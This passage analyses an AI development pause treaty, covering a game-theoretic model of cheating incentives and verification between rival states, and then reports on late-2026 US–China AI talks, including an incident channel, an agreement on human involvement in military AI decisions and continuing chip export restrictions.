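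Governments may still refuse to sign without some protection for their relative position. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that restrained itself alone could put itself at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger, because its rival would carry on. The history of Principle 5 supports this point. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union both insisted that disarmament should give neither an advantage, even though nuclear war threatened them both.

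Gan's example can help show how far a shared danger would replace this test. In it, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country secretly advances and 10 per cent if both keep the pause. If governments put the first risk above 34 per cent, and nothing else changed, they would value even a successful secret advance less than the pause. Neither would then want to cheat, even without inspectors. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because stopping alone would be worse, so each would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

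Cheating could even become easier if a race is very dangerous. In the model, the leader deters a secret advance by threatening to restart its own programme. Gan also ran the model with the risks from his main scenario, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than carry out its threat, so the follower could ignore it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous and the threat would become believable, but the pause could then hold only until month 10.4.

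Governments may also disagree about the risk. If A expects a catastrophe and B does not, A might accept terms that leave it much weaker, and B might break them. The shared danger is a strong reason to want an agreement. It should make governments more willing to tolerate small or temporary shifts in either side's favour, but it does not determine how many chips each should keep.

### Talks between the United States and China

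In late 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI but had not agreed to limit chips, models or training runs. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes an almost identical Chinese statement from the next day, which uses the term "AI" instead.

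In a November speech on American aims, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The joint work so far resembles Stage One of the 2025 draft, plus the incident channel from Stage Two.

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement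 from the talks included the agreement.

The two countries went on competing. On 16 November the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

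It is doubtful that a rule requiring a person to approve attacks would affect both sides equally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Waiting for approval would most disadvantage whichever side would have gained most from speed. Neither government has said how it would check that the other was obeying the rule.
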